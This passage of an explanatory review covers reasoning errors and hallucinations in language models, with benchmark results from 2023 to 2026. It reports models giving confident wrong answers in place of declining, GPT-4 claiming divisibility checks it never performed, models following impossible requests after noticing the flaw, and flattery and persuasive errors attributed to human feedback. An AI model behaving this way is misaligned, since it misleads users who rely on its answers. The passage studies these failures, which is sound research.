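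About 97% of ChatGPT-3.5's answers and 85% of GPT-4's contained a chain of thought, while text-davinci-003 replied with a phrase such as "30 days". To measure the effect of this difference, the researchers added "Let's use algebra to solve this problem" to text-davinci-003's prompts. The model then wrote out steps every time, and its score rose from 5% to 28%. But many of its strategies were bad, and the share of answers that were neither correct nor the tempting wrong answer rose from 15% to 43%.

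The researchers also told the ChatGPT models to give the shortest possible answer and no explanation. ChatGPT-3.5's score did not change significantly, and GPT-4's fell only from 95% to 88%. Because most of the improvement remained without the written steps, those steps probably did not produce most of it.

Familiarity with the puzzles better explains ChatGPT's performance on the arithmetic problems. When the prompt included solved problems of the same type, text-davinci-003's accuracy rose from 2% to 92% on the widget problems with two examples, from 12% to 92% on the doubling problems with seven, and from 0% to 78% on the price problems with 30. A model can solve each type with a fixed recipe. It can repeat the duration for widget problems, subtract one day from the total for doubling problems, and subtract the price difference from the total and halve the result for price problems. ChatGPT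 could have learned these recipes from puzzles in its training data, in which case a high score would be weak evidence of how it reasons in general.

The false-assumption questions vary much more, so no recipe covers them. Text-davinci-003's score rose from 18% to 54% when the prompt told it to check for invalid assumptions, and to over 64% with ten or more examples. Those examples closed about four-fifths of the gap to ChatGPT-3.5 without changing the model's parameters. Text-davinci-003 could already detect most of the false assumptions, and later training made ChatGPT do so without a reminder. Human feedback could well have caused this change, as OpenAI's researchers had predicted when they proposed adding false-premise prompts to the training data, but so could supervised fine-tuning on good dialogues.

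Another weakness of the comparison is that the models received different prompts, which may explain part of the difference in style. Text-davinci-003 received each question between the labels "Question:" and "Answer:", a format that suggests a short reply, while the ChatGPT models received it as a chat message.

### Answers that are rare in ordinary text

Other errors persisted after this training. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted where these errors would occur from the pretraining objective, which is to predict text. A model trained this way should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven such tasks.

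GPT-4 often made errors when decoding a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places through the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Well" becomes "Jryy", and moving each letter back 13 places recovers it. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely string of words, although the procedure is the same. Similarly, it reversed the order of a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence, and 53% when it was not.

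GPT-4 correctly decoded a message encoded with a shift of 13 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." When McCoy and colleagues encoded the same sentence with a shift of 12, GPT-4 answered, "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The answer is fluent English and starts with the right letter, but otherwise has little to do with the message. A shift of 13 is more than 100 times as common in internet text as a shift of 12.

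Arithmetic followed the same pattern. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

A model that decodes letters well, but not perfectly, can still choose a likely answer over the correct one. Suppose the coded letters favour the correct sentence over a wrong one by 100 to 1, but the wrong sentence is 1,000 times as common in ordinary text. A model that combines the two ratios will favour the wrong sentence by 10 to 1. Decoding more accurately or giving less weight to how common a sentence is would overcome this.

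The GPT-4 that McCoy and colleagues tested had been through RLHF and still had the problem. They analysed only the effects of next-word prediction and left instruction tuning for later work, because pretraining is much longer and so probably shapes a model more. Such errors are also hard to fix with human ratings, since the sentence about the apocalypse looks like a good answer to a rater who does not decode the message. A short program can check any decoding instantly.

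In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning to solve problems with a long chain of thought. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their tests on o1. It did much better than earlier models on unusual versions of common tasks. For example, it correctly formed acronyms from the first letters of words 100% of the time and from the second letters 99.9% of the time.

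The newer training greatly reduced the effect of the old bias toward likely answers, but o1's accuracy on the shift cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. It did about as well on the hardest messages as GPT-4 had done on easy ones in 2023. It also generated more reasoning tokens when the answer was unlikely, even on some tasks where its accuracy barely differed. When the researchers made a sorting task harder by using only words that begin with "i", o1 did better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order.

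### Facts that models learn in one direction

The GPT-4 of 2023 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but failed to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found the same asymmetry for many celebrities in *The Reversal Curse*. They asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it named a parent 79% of the time. When they asked for the child of each parent in the resulting 1,573 pairs, GPT-4 answered correctly at least once in ten tries for only 33% of them.

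This test has a weakness, because nobody outside OpenAI knew how often each fact appeared in the training data, or in which order. So Berglund and colleagues also fine-tuned base models on invented facts, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne." They had GPT-4 write the names and descriptions, then paired them at random. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) explains that this kept the pretraining data from helping or interfering.

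The training set contained 30 paraphrases of each fact, always with the name and description in the same order. For facts trained with the description first, the largest GPT-3 model gave the correct name from the description 96.7% of the time. It almost never did so for facts trained with the name first. Larger models, different training settings and extra examples of facts in both orders did not help.

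This error occurs when a model has to recall a fact it learned in training. Learning to predict "Uriah Hawthorne" after a description does not teach a model to predict the description after "Uriah Hawthorne". GPT-4 could reverse a fact without trouble if the fact was in the prompt, so it could reason that if A is B, then B is A.

Post-training did not cause the asymmetry. Berglund and colleagues considered whether OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about individuals, which might have made it decline to answer. But Meta's Llama-1 base models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

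Preference training is also poorly suited to fixing this error, because it mostly reweights answers that a model already gives. In the experiment with invented facts, the model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the same dataset. It would almost never write the correct name, so raters would rarely have a correct answer to reward. Raters could write the missing answers themselves, but they would have to do so for each fact separately.

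The remedies researchers found change how models learn from text. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model that learns by filling in blanks instead of only predicting the next word. On one of the reversed tasks, GLM got about 80% right and Llama got none. Fine-tuning Llama with a modified objective raised its score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues at Meta trained models on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. These models did far better on reversed questions than ordinary models trained with the same amount of computing.

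### Alice's brothers and sisters

Alice has four sisters and one brother. How many sisters does Alice's brother have? The answer is five, Alice's four sisters plus Alice herself. *Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024) tested dozens of models on four versions of this problem that differ only in the numbers.

A GPT-4 model from June 2023 answered each version of the question 60 times. It was almost never right when there were four sisters and one brother, but almost always right when there were one sister and four brothers, whether the prompt asked for careful reasoning or a bare answer. Among the other models of the time, GPT-4o averaged 65% and Claude 3 Opus 43%. Most stayed below 20%, and some that did well on standard exams never gave a correct answer.

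Three control questions described the same family but asked how many siblings Alice has, how many brothers her sister has, or how many girls there are in total. Most of the models got nearly all of these right, and their accuracy did not vary much between versions. The answer to the last question is also Alice's sisters plus one, so the correct answers show that the models could do the sum and count Alice as a girl. They failed when they had to work out the family relationships from her brother's position.

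The phrase "complete reasoning breakdown" in the paper's subtitle overstates its evidence for the best models. Nezhurina and colleagues do not conclude that reasoning is entirely absent, and they found that the better models' correct answers usually came with correct reasoning. Their results are strong evidence that the models' reasoning was unreliable. Adding the redundant sentence "Alice is female" raised average scores, but scores still swung between versions of the problem. Running a model several times and taking its most common answer would not help on the hard versions, because the most common answer was wrong.

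Human feedback had a better chance of fixing this error than the one with reversed facts, because a rater can check the answer in seconds and GPT-4 already produced correct reasoning on some versions, which could be rewarded. But improvement on one set of numbers does not easily carry over to another. Even after RLHF, GPT-4 went from almost always right to almost always wrong when only the numbers changed. Training on automatically checked answers did not guarantee the transfer either. Nezhurina and colleagues also saw strong swings in accuracy across versions of the problem in two early reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1.

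### Did GPT-4 get worse at recognising primes?

In the summer of 2023, a paper seemed to show that in three months GPT-4 had lost its ability to identify prime numbers. For the paper's first version, researchers asked the March and June releases whether each of 500 numbers was prime. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, the score fell from 97.6% to 2.4%.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so they tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March release of GPT-4 called nearly all of them prime, and the June release called nearly all of them composite. GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. They concluded that all four models were guessing and that only the preferred guess had changed. In a typical transcript, GPT-4 listed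 the primes it needed to divide by, then stated that none of them divided the number, without doing any division.

They distinguished capability, which comes from pretraining, from behaviour, which fine-tuning can change. Pretraining is too expensive to repeat for an update, while fine-tuning is cheap and frequent, so a sudden change between two releases is more likely to be a change in behaviour.

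Chen, Zaharia and Zou then revised the test in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) to include 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% in March to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. A model that always guesses "prime" would get 50% on this set, so GPT-4's March score seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor.

The choice of composites probably explains the difference. Chen and colleagues chose random composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about two-thirds of which are even or end in 5. A rule that calls those numbers composite and everything else prime would score about 84%, the same as GPT-4 in March. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded numbers with a factor below 30, so the rule would fail on all of theirs. The transcripts Chen and colleagues published fit this explanation. GPT-4 correctly said that 16,450 is not prime because it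 is even and that 9,175 is not prime because it is divisible by 5, but it wrongly claimed that 4,323 is not divisible by 3.

Another test in the revised paper gives better evidence that behaviour had changed. GPT-4 had to count the "happy" numbers in a short interval. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits leads to 1. For example, 13 is happy because 1² + 3² = 10 and 1² + 0² = 1. GPT-4's score fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June. The prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, but the June release had largely stopped providing it, and its average answer shrank from about 2,160 characters to 10. When Chen and colleagues did not ask for steps, the March release got 27% right and the June release got 32%, so the newer model was no worse at answering directly. Its score fell because it usually left out the steps that had made the older model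 accurate.

OpenAI did not explain the change, so nobody outside the company can say whether RLHF caused it. Either way, it hurt users who had built software around the March release, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged.

### Common-sense questions since 2024

The scores above are for models that their developers have long since replaced. SimpleBench, a set of trick questions about space, time and social situations, includes scores for several later generations. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page, it has 213 questions with six options each, and a model's score is its average over five runs. Random guessing would score about 17%.

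| Model | SimpleBench score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 17.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 25.1% |
| o1-preview | 41.7% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 56.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 76.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 81.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.6% |
| People | 83.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% |

The scores for GPT-6 Astra and the two Claude models come from a copy of the leaderboard on Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) page, recorded on 8 September 2026. The statement on SimpleBench's site that people outperform every model tested has since been crossed out. The human score comes from only nine people, who answered 25 questions each. With 225 answers, chance alone could move their score by about 5 points either way, so the best models are roughly level with this group.

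The standard SimpleBench prompt tells a model to pick the most realistic answer, which may help it notice a trick. Models can do much worse without such a hint. In February 2026 a question from the social network Mastodon spread widely: if you want to wash your car, should you walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away? *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) recounts that the person who posted it had tried four chatbots, and all of them recommended walking, overlooking that the car has to be at the car wash. Marcus and Davis had used unstated physical facts of this kind to trip up GPT-3 in 2020.

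Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* asked each model once, with no other instructions, whether to walk or drive to a car wash, and 42 recommended walking. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro were among the 11 that correctly chose driving, but the newer GPT-5.2 had trouble with the question. A single run of one question is a weak basis for ranking models. *BrainBench* (2026) includes hidden physical conditions of this kind as one category in a larger set of trick questions.

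The answer also depends heavily on the surrounding prompt. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with short instructions for structuring its reasoning. With those instructions alone, the model gave the correct answer, driving, in 100 of 100 runs. When the same instructions were part of a long prompt like those companies use in products, it did so in 6 of 20 runs with one prompt and in none of 20 with another. The model could clearly work out the answer, so these failures came from how it was prompted, as many of GPT-3's had.

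*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested for this pattern on a larger scale, using 1,145 requests that cannot work. Each problem is surrounded by numbers that invite a calculation. The requests include help with carrying water in a slotted spoon, lighting a lighter 50 metres underwater and paying with a photograph of banknotes. A model passes if it identifies the problem without also producing a plan. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 54.8% of the time, GPT-5.5 passed 45.5%, and eight of the 12 models passed less than 30%. Models did worse when a request contained more numbers.

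These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues kept only requests that a strong model had failed. In their analysis of the failures, GPT-5.5 missed the problem completely in 32.4% of cases, and in another 21.7% it detected the problem but still followed the request.

For four other models, Wu and colleagues took the cases in which a model had mentioned the problem but complied anyway, and asked about the underlying fact without the misleading task. More than 90% of the answers were then correct. The researchers conclude that the models have the knowledge and that the task suppresses it. This is convincing for the cases they retested, but less so for those in which the model never mentioned the problem, which they did not retest. However, adding a general instruction to check whether a task is feasible raised scores substantially across the whole benchmark, so in at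 least some of those cases too, the model had the knowledge but the original prompt did not elicit it.

Human feedback could reduce these errors if raters reward a model for challenging an impossible request, or increase them if raters prefer a complete and helpful-looking plan. Wu and colleagues did not compare models before and after preference training, so their results cannot separate these two effects.

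### How reliable the best models were in late 2026

On 24 November 2026, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google published *Humanity's First Exam*, which tests 18 models on questions that people find easy. They chose questions that are simple to explain and surprising for a leading model to fail. They arranged the 544 prompts in groups of four close variants, much as Nezhurina and colleagues had varied the Alice problem.

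The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try and got at least one variant right in every group. But they got all four variants right in only 85.8% of the groups on average, with individual models ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The top score did not go to a Google model, according to Rojas (2026) in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*. Some faster, cheaper models were far less consistent, and one got all four variants right in just 18.6% of the groups.

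Most of the drop for the best models is what independent errors would produce. A model that is right 97% of the time will get four tries in a row right about 89% of the time. The lower figure is therefore not evidence of swings like those of GPT-4 in 2023, which was nearly always right on one version of the Alice problem and nearly always wrong on another. Still, a 3% error rate adds up quickly for anyone who relies on a model for many small tasks.

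The remaining errors are also different in kind, with about 73% of the wrong answers involving images. One prompt shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Longer reasoning helped much less with image questions than with text, since it cannot easily correct a detail that the model misread in the picture.

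## Wrong answers in place of non-answers: the 2024 reliability study and the dispute over guessing

Most tests of simple reasoning sort answers only into right and wrong. A model can also fail to answer, which is usually safer than a confident mistake for a user who can't check the result. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) counted non-answers separately. They concluded that wrong answers replaced non-answers as developers made models larger and trained them to follow instructions.

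### Thirty-two models and three kinds of response

The researchers tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023. Ten were GPT models, from the smallest GPT-3 to two versions of GPT-4. Ten came from Meta's LLaMA series and twelve from BLOOM, which the BigScience research project developed in the open. Each model answered five sets of questions.

| Task set | Questions | What the model has to do | Measure of difficulty |
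|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 3,142 | Add two numbers of 1 to 100 digits | Number of carries |
| Anagrams | 1,570 | Rearrange 3 to 20 letters into a word | Number of letters |
| City geography | 2,341 | Name the largest city within a given distance of another | How little known the city is |
| Science | 1,544 | Answer multiple-choice questions, from basic to graduate level | People's ratings |
| Text transformation | 730 | Reformat or edit a text, such as a conference schedule | Length of the text and amount of change |

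Zhou and colleagues asked each question in 15 phrasings that people might naturally use, with the temperature set to 0. They used simple programs to grade the roughly 4.2 million responses.

They also wanted to know whether models fail where people would expect them to. They surveyed people about how hard the questions seemed, then converted each measure of difficulty into a score from 0 to 100. The score estimates what percentage of people the participants would expect to fail. Unscrambling "efe" (fee) scores 18, "ngiotuq" (quoting) scores 50, and a 16-letter jumble of "acknowledgements" scores 97.

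Every response counted as correct, avoidant or incorrect. Avoidant responses include refusals, hedges and any text that doesn't answer the question. To describe what a model does when it fails to give the right answer, the researchers divided the number of incorrect responses (i) by the number that were either avoidant (a) or incorrect:

i / (a + i)

They called models with a high ratio "ultracrepidarian", a word for people who give opinions on subjects they don't know about. These made-up counts for 100 questions show how the ratio works.

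| Made-up model | Correct | Avoidant | Incorrect | i / (a + i) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 50 | 20 | 29% |
| B | 60 | 5 | 35 | 88% |
| C | 90 | 1 | 9 | 90% |

Model B has a higher ratio than model A and also gives more wrong answers. Model C has the highest ratio but gives the fewest wrong answers, because it is nearly always right. So a high ratio doesn't prove that a model often misleads people.

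### More right answers, but no safe range

The post-trained models were right more often than the base models, and their results depended less on how the prompt was phrased. The base model davinci could solve some easy questions only with carefully chosen prompts, which is another sign that post-training brings out abilities the base model already has.

But the researchers found that no model family was reliably free of errors at any level of difficulty. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. It came closest to avoiding errors on the science questions, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. No LLaMA model got even 60% of the easiest questions right.

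Models fail at some tasks rated easy partly because the scale measures what people find difficult. Models read tokens instead of letters, so a short anagram may not be easy for them. The finding still matters because users can only go by what looks easy to them. Someone who has seen a model add two 50-digit numbers won't expect it to fail at "Add 3913 and 92".

Avoidance fell sharply from the smallest GPT-3 model to text-davinci-003, rose slightly in GPT-3.5-turbo and almost disappeared in GPT-4. Wrong answers replaced much of this avoidance. Unlike a cautious person, the models did not avoid hard questions much more often than easy ones. As questions got harder, the share of wrong answers usually rose faster than the share of avoidant ones.

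In a second study, people marked the models' responses as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. They often accepted wrong answers, even to questions they recognized as hard. They rarely did so on easy additions and on a wider range of anagrams, where answers are simple to check. Most participants were not experts, and specialists might have caught more errors, but people often ask models about subjects they don't know well.

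### The same change without human preferences

The GPT results cannot show which stage of training replaced non-answers with wrong answers, because OpenAI changed both the base model and the post-training between davinci and GPT-4.

LLaMA and BLOOM allow a cleaner comparison because three Llama 2 models and six BLOOM models each came in a base version and a post-trained version with the same pretraining. Post-training should therefore account for any difference between the two versions. The post-trained models avoided far fewer questions and gave many more wrong answers. Even without post-training, larger models trained with more computing power gave more right answers but also considerably more wrong ones.

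The BLOOM pairs are especially informative about RLHF, because BigScience did not use it. The post-trained versions, called BLOOMz, had supervised fine-tuning on a large collection of language tasks in many languages, with no human ratings of the answers. Since BLOOMz showed the same shift as the other families, training a model to complete tasks is apparently enough to cause it. Meta's chat models had supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and safety training, so the LLaMA pairs don't show how much RLHF added. (One BLOOM pair is also imperfect, because the researchers ran the largest BLOOMz in a compressed form to fit it on their hardware.)

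The study therefore does not prove that human preferences taught models to guess. Readers could easily think it does, because the paper's introduction lists instruction fine-tuning as a kind of human feedback.

### Whether the early models were cautious

Much of the base models' avoidance was text that nobody could read as an answer. If davinci responded to an anagram with three more anagrams, the response would count as avoidant, even though the model was continuing the text, as base models do, rather than holding back because it was unsure. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless classed correct and avoidant responses together as "prudent", which suggests a caution the base models mostly lacked.

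This weakens the claim that post-training made models less prudent, but not the claim about users. A user may believe a plausible wrong answer, whereas an irrelevant reply wastes their time. The researchers also reported that when post-trained models avoided a question, they more often admitted that they didn't know the answer. The researchers called this a positive trend, but found it inconsistent and too small to make up for the overall fall in avoidance.

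Comparing GPT-3.5-turbo with GPT-4 gives better evidence of lost caution, because both models normally reply to the question. GPT-4 avoided fewer questions, but it could also answer more of them correctly. The drop in avoidance alone therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 had become more likely to guess.

Other researchers mostly praised the study but thought it was out of date. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024), Pablo Haya of the Autonomous University of Madrid noted that all the models dated from 2023 or earlier. He tried the paper's example prompts on OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview and saw a significant improvement where GPT-4 had failed. Andreas Kaltenbrunner of the Open University of Catalonia also regretted that the study didn't include o1, which had come out only two weeks earlier. He said anagrams, long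 additions and city distances are particularly hard for language models, and doubted that many people use the models for such tasks.

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues published an online collection of examples from the newer models o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1. O1-preview unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence", but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". On some very hard questions, the o1 models spent more than 100 seconds reasoning and then gave a wrong answer instead of responding that they could not solve the problem.

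The researchers called these examples anecdotal, and they chose the unsolved questions from the hardest 1% of each set. The examples show that the old kinds of error still occurred, but not how often. Haya's test was also informal, and the two are compatible because o1-preview could have made far fewer errors than GPT-4 and still have failed an occasional easy question.

Some of the same researchers later tried to make models' errors easier to predict. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each question's demands, such as how much knowledge or attention it requires. They used these ratings to describe what a model can do and to predict whether it would answer a new question correctly. If such predictions are accurate enough, software could warn users to check an answer even when the model states it confidently.

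### Why guessing pays

The reliability study showed that models answer questions they should decline, but it could only suggest why. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proposed an explanation that begins with pretraining. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI.

A model that always said "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be bad at predicting ordinary text, which is full of names and dates. To predict such text well, a model has to give some probability to plausible dates even for a person whose birthday it has never seen. When it writes about that person, it will sometimes produce one of those dates. Kalai and colleagues made this precise by comparing writing with the simpler task of telling valid statements from false ones:

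error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V| / |E| − δ

The error rate is how often the model writes something false. The misclassification rate is how often the model's probabilities misclassify a statement as valid or false, when half of the statements are valid. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements, and δ measures miscalibration, which should be small after pretraining.

Suppose the training text always gives a birthday, but the model has never seen a particular person's. It can't tell the right date from the wrong ones, so its misclassification rate is 50%. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". If δ is 0, the error rate is at least 1 − 2/364, or about 99%.

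Models rarely make mistakes about facts that appear often in the training data, such as the capital of a country. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues showed that a base model's error rate should be at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because many one-off facts in a sample suggest that it missed many more.

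The theory depends on how it defines an error. *Innovation* (2026) notes that an earlier version by Kalai and Santosh Vempala defined truth only by the training text. For a model trained on Wikipedia, any statement absent from Wikipedia counted as a hallucination, even if it was true. The 2025 version allows any set of statements to count as errors, but assumes that the training text contains none of them. Real training text contains falsehoods, which should make the error rate higher.

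Post-training could teach a model to decline questions it can't answer. Kalai and colleagues argued that the usual way of grading models discourages this. A right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0. A model therefore scores higher on average by guessing, even when asked for a birthday, where a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

Now suppose that a wrong answer costs L points, while "I don't know" still earns 0:

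average score for guessing = p − L(1 − p)

If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and a non-answer earns 0, the expected score for answering is above 0 only if the probability of being right, p, is greater than L / (1 + L). With a penalty of 1 point, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure. The threshold rises to 75% with a penalty of 3 points and 90% with a penalty of 9.

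In a made-up test of 1,000 questions, two models can answer the same 600 correctly without guessing. A guess on any of the other 400 has a 10% chance of being right. One model declines all 400, and the other guesses and gets 40 right and 360 wrong.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Model that declines | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 640 |
| 1 | 600 | 280 |
| 3 | 600 | −440 |

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, and its instructions could lead a grader to rate an admission of ignorance below an answer with factual errors. The researchers proposed keeping the existing benchmarks but adding a penalty for errors and stating it in each question, to make clear when a model should guess.

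### Evidence that accuracy scores favour guessing

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the paper, compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini slightly ahead, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. If each right answer earned 1 point and each wrong answer lost 1, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini −4.

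*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested whether accuracy scores would discourage developers from adopting a simple remedy. A model answered each SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and declined to answer otherwise. The table shows the results in percent. The figures for wrong answers are calculated from the paper's scores with and without a penalty.

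| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | Declined, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from Claude Opus 4.5. It also lowered the accuracy of all four, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the researchers added a 1-point penalty, all four models scored higher with the check.

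They also measured how instructions affect a model's willingness to guess. Without instructions about scoring, GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of the SimpleQA questions, got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. When the prompt said that only correct answers earned credit, it declined 1.5%, got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. The 2024 reliability study's measure, i / (a + i), which is the share of wrong answers among wrong answers and non-answers combined, rose from 25% to 98%. The ratio therefore reflects both how a model interprets its task and whether it can recognize questions it can't answer.

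GPT-5-mini had also been mostly right to decline. When told to guess, it answered about 62 percentage points more of the questions, but its accuracy rose by only about 6 points, and roughly one in eleven of the extra answers was right.

### Objections to the explanation

The arithmetic proves that guessing is the best strategy on most benchmarks, but it doesn't prove that this caused models to guess. OpenAI concedes in its blog post that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. The proposed link is indirect, through developers choosing data, training methods and finished models partly by their scores. Kalai and colleagues did not test this link by training models that differed only in how developers had scored them. GPT-5-thinking-mini is also a partial counterexample, since OpenAI released it even though it was slightly less accurate than o4-mini.

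Benchmarks cannot explain all of the guessing in the 2024 study. The larger base models gave more wrong answers before any post-training, which fits the argument that errors begin in pretraining better than the argument that benchmark scores reward guessing. Human raters could also encourage guessing, as a benchmark can, if they prefer an answer to an admission of ignorance. But OpenAI had told the raters for InstructGPT to reward humility, and that model hedged even when a question had a clear answer. Human feedback can evidently push a model toward guessing or hedging, depending on what the raters reward.

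A model also needs an accurate estimate of how likely it is to be right, which a better scoring rule doesn't provide. In the 2026 experiments, all four models declined more often when Kalai and colleagues told them that an error would lose the equivalent of 3 or 9 points. Without the consistency check, they still scored below zero, so declining every question would have scored higher. New scoring rules would expose this overconfidence and give developers a reason to reduce it, but developers would still have to find a way to do so.

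Another difficulty is that people rarely say how sure they want a model to be. Kalai and colleagues accept that questions without a stated penalty are closer to real use. A wrong guess about an acronym does little harm, but one about the capacity of a lift could be dangerous, and a model in ordinary use has to distinguish such cases without being told. Their three categories also leave out useful responses such as "probably 1912, but check", which neither decline the question nor claim certainty.

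Some critics say that no change in scoring will help because hallucinations are inevitable. Kalai and colleagues answer that a program would never hallucinate if it only looked up a fixed list of facts, did sums on a calculator and said "I don't know" to everything else. This refutes the claim that hallucinations are strictly inevitable, but such a program would be far less useful than a chatbot. The practical question is how many right answers a developer has to give up to avoid a given number of wrong ones.

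### How often newer models declined by late 2026

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis penalises guessing in its AA-Omniscience benchmark, which asks difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above 0 when the benchmark launched in November 2025, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones.

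The top score was 33 by spring 2026 and 54 by autumn. The real improvement was probably larger, because the autumn score comes from a new version of the test, from which the firm had removed questions that had become too easy.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not fully correct. This is almost the same as i / (a + i), but the denominator also includes partial answers. The table gives rounded percentages for three models, some of which follow from the others by arithmetic.

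| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (spring 2026) | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (autumn 2026) | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (autumn 2026) | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11 |

Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model on the autumn list, but Gemini 4 Carbon scored highest after the penalty, 54 to 46. Gemini got fewer questions right but gave less than a quarter as many wrong answers. Some newer models decline much more often than their predecessors did, while others still answer most of the questions they can't get right.

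Google's models seem to have changed the most. Gemini 3 Pro declined only about 1% of the SimpleQA questions in the experiments by Kalai and colleagues, though the two tests are too different for an exact comparison. Both tests use finished models, so they can't show whether the change came from human feedback, automatically checked answers or something else.

A low hallucination rate can also mean that a model declines to answer too often. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate on the autumn list, at 4%, but it was not among the three models with the highest scores, so it got at most about 48% of the questions right.

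## Errors that human feedback introduces: from early warnings to the GPT-4o rollback of 2025

Human feedback can encourage other faults besides guessing. In RLHF, the reward model is an imperfect proxy for what raters like, which is itself an imperfect proxy for what is true and useful. Training may produce answers that score highly although people would dislike them, a problem that a more accurate reward model would reduce. It may also produce wrong answers that people like, and greater accuracy would not help with these because the reward model would correctly predict that raters approve.

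InstructGPT's hedging and GPT-4's overconfidence may both have arisen this way. Researchers have also attributed flattery, padding, persuasive wrong answers and a loss of variety to human feedback, though the evidence is much stronger for some of these problems than for others.

### Training too hard against a reward model

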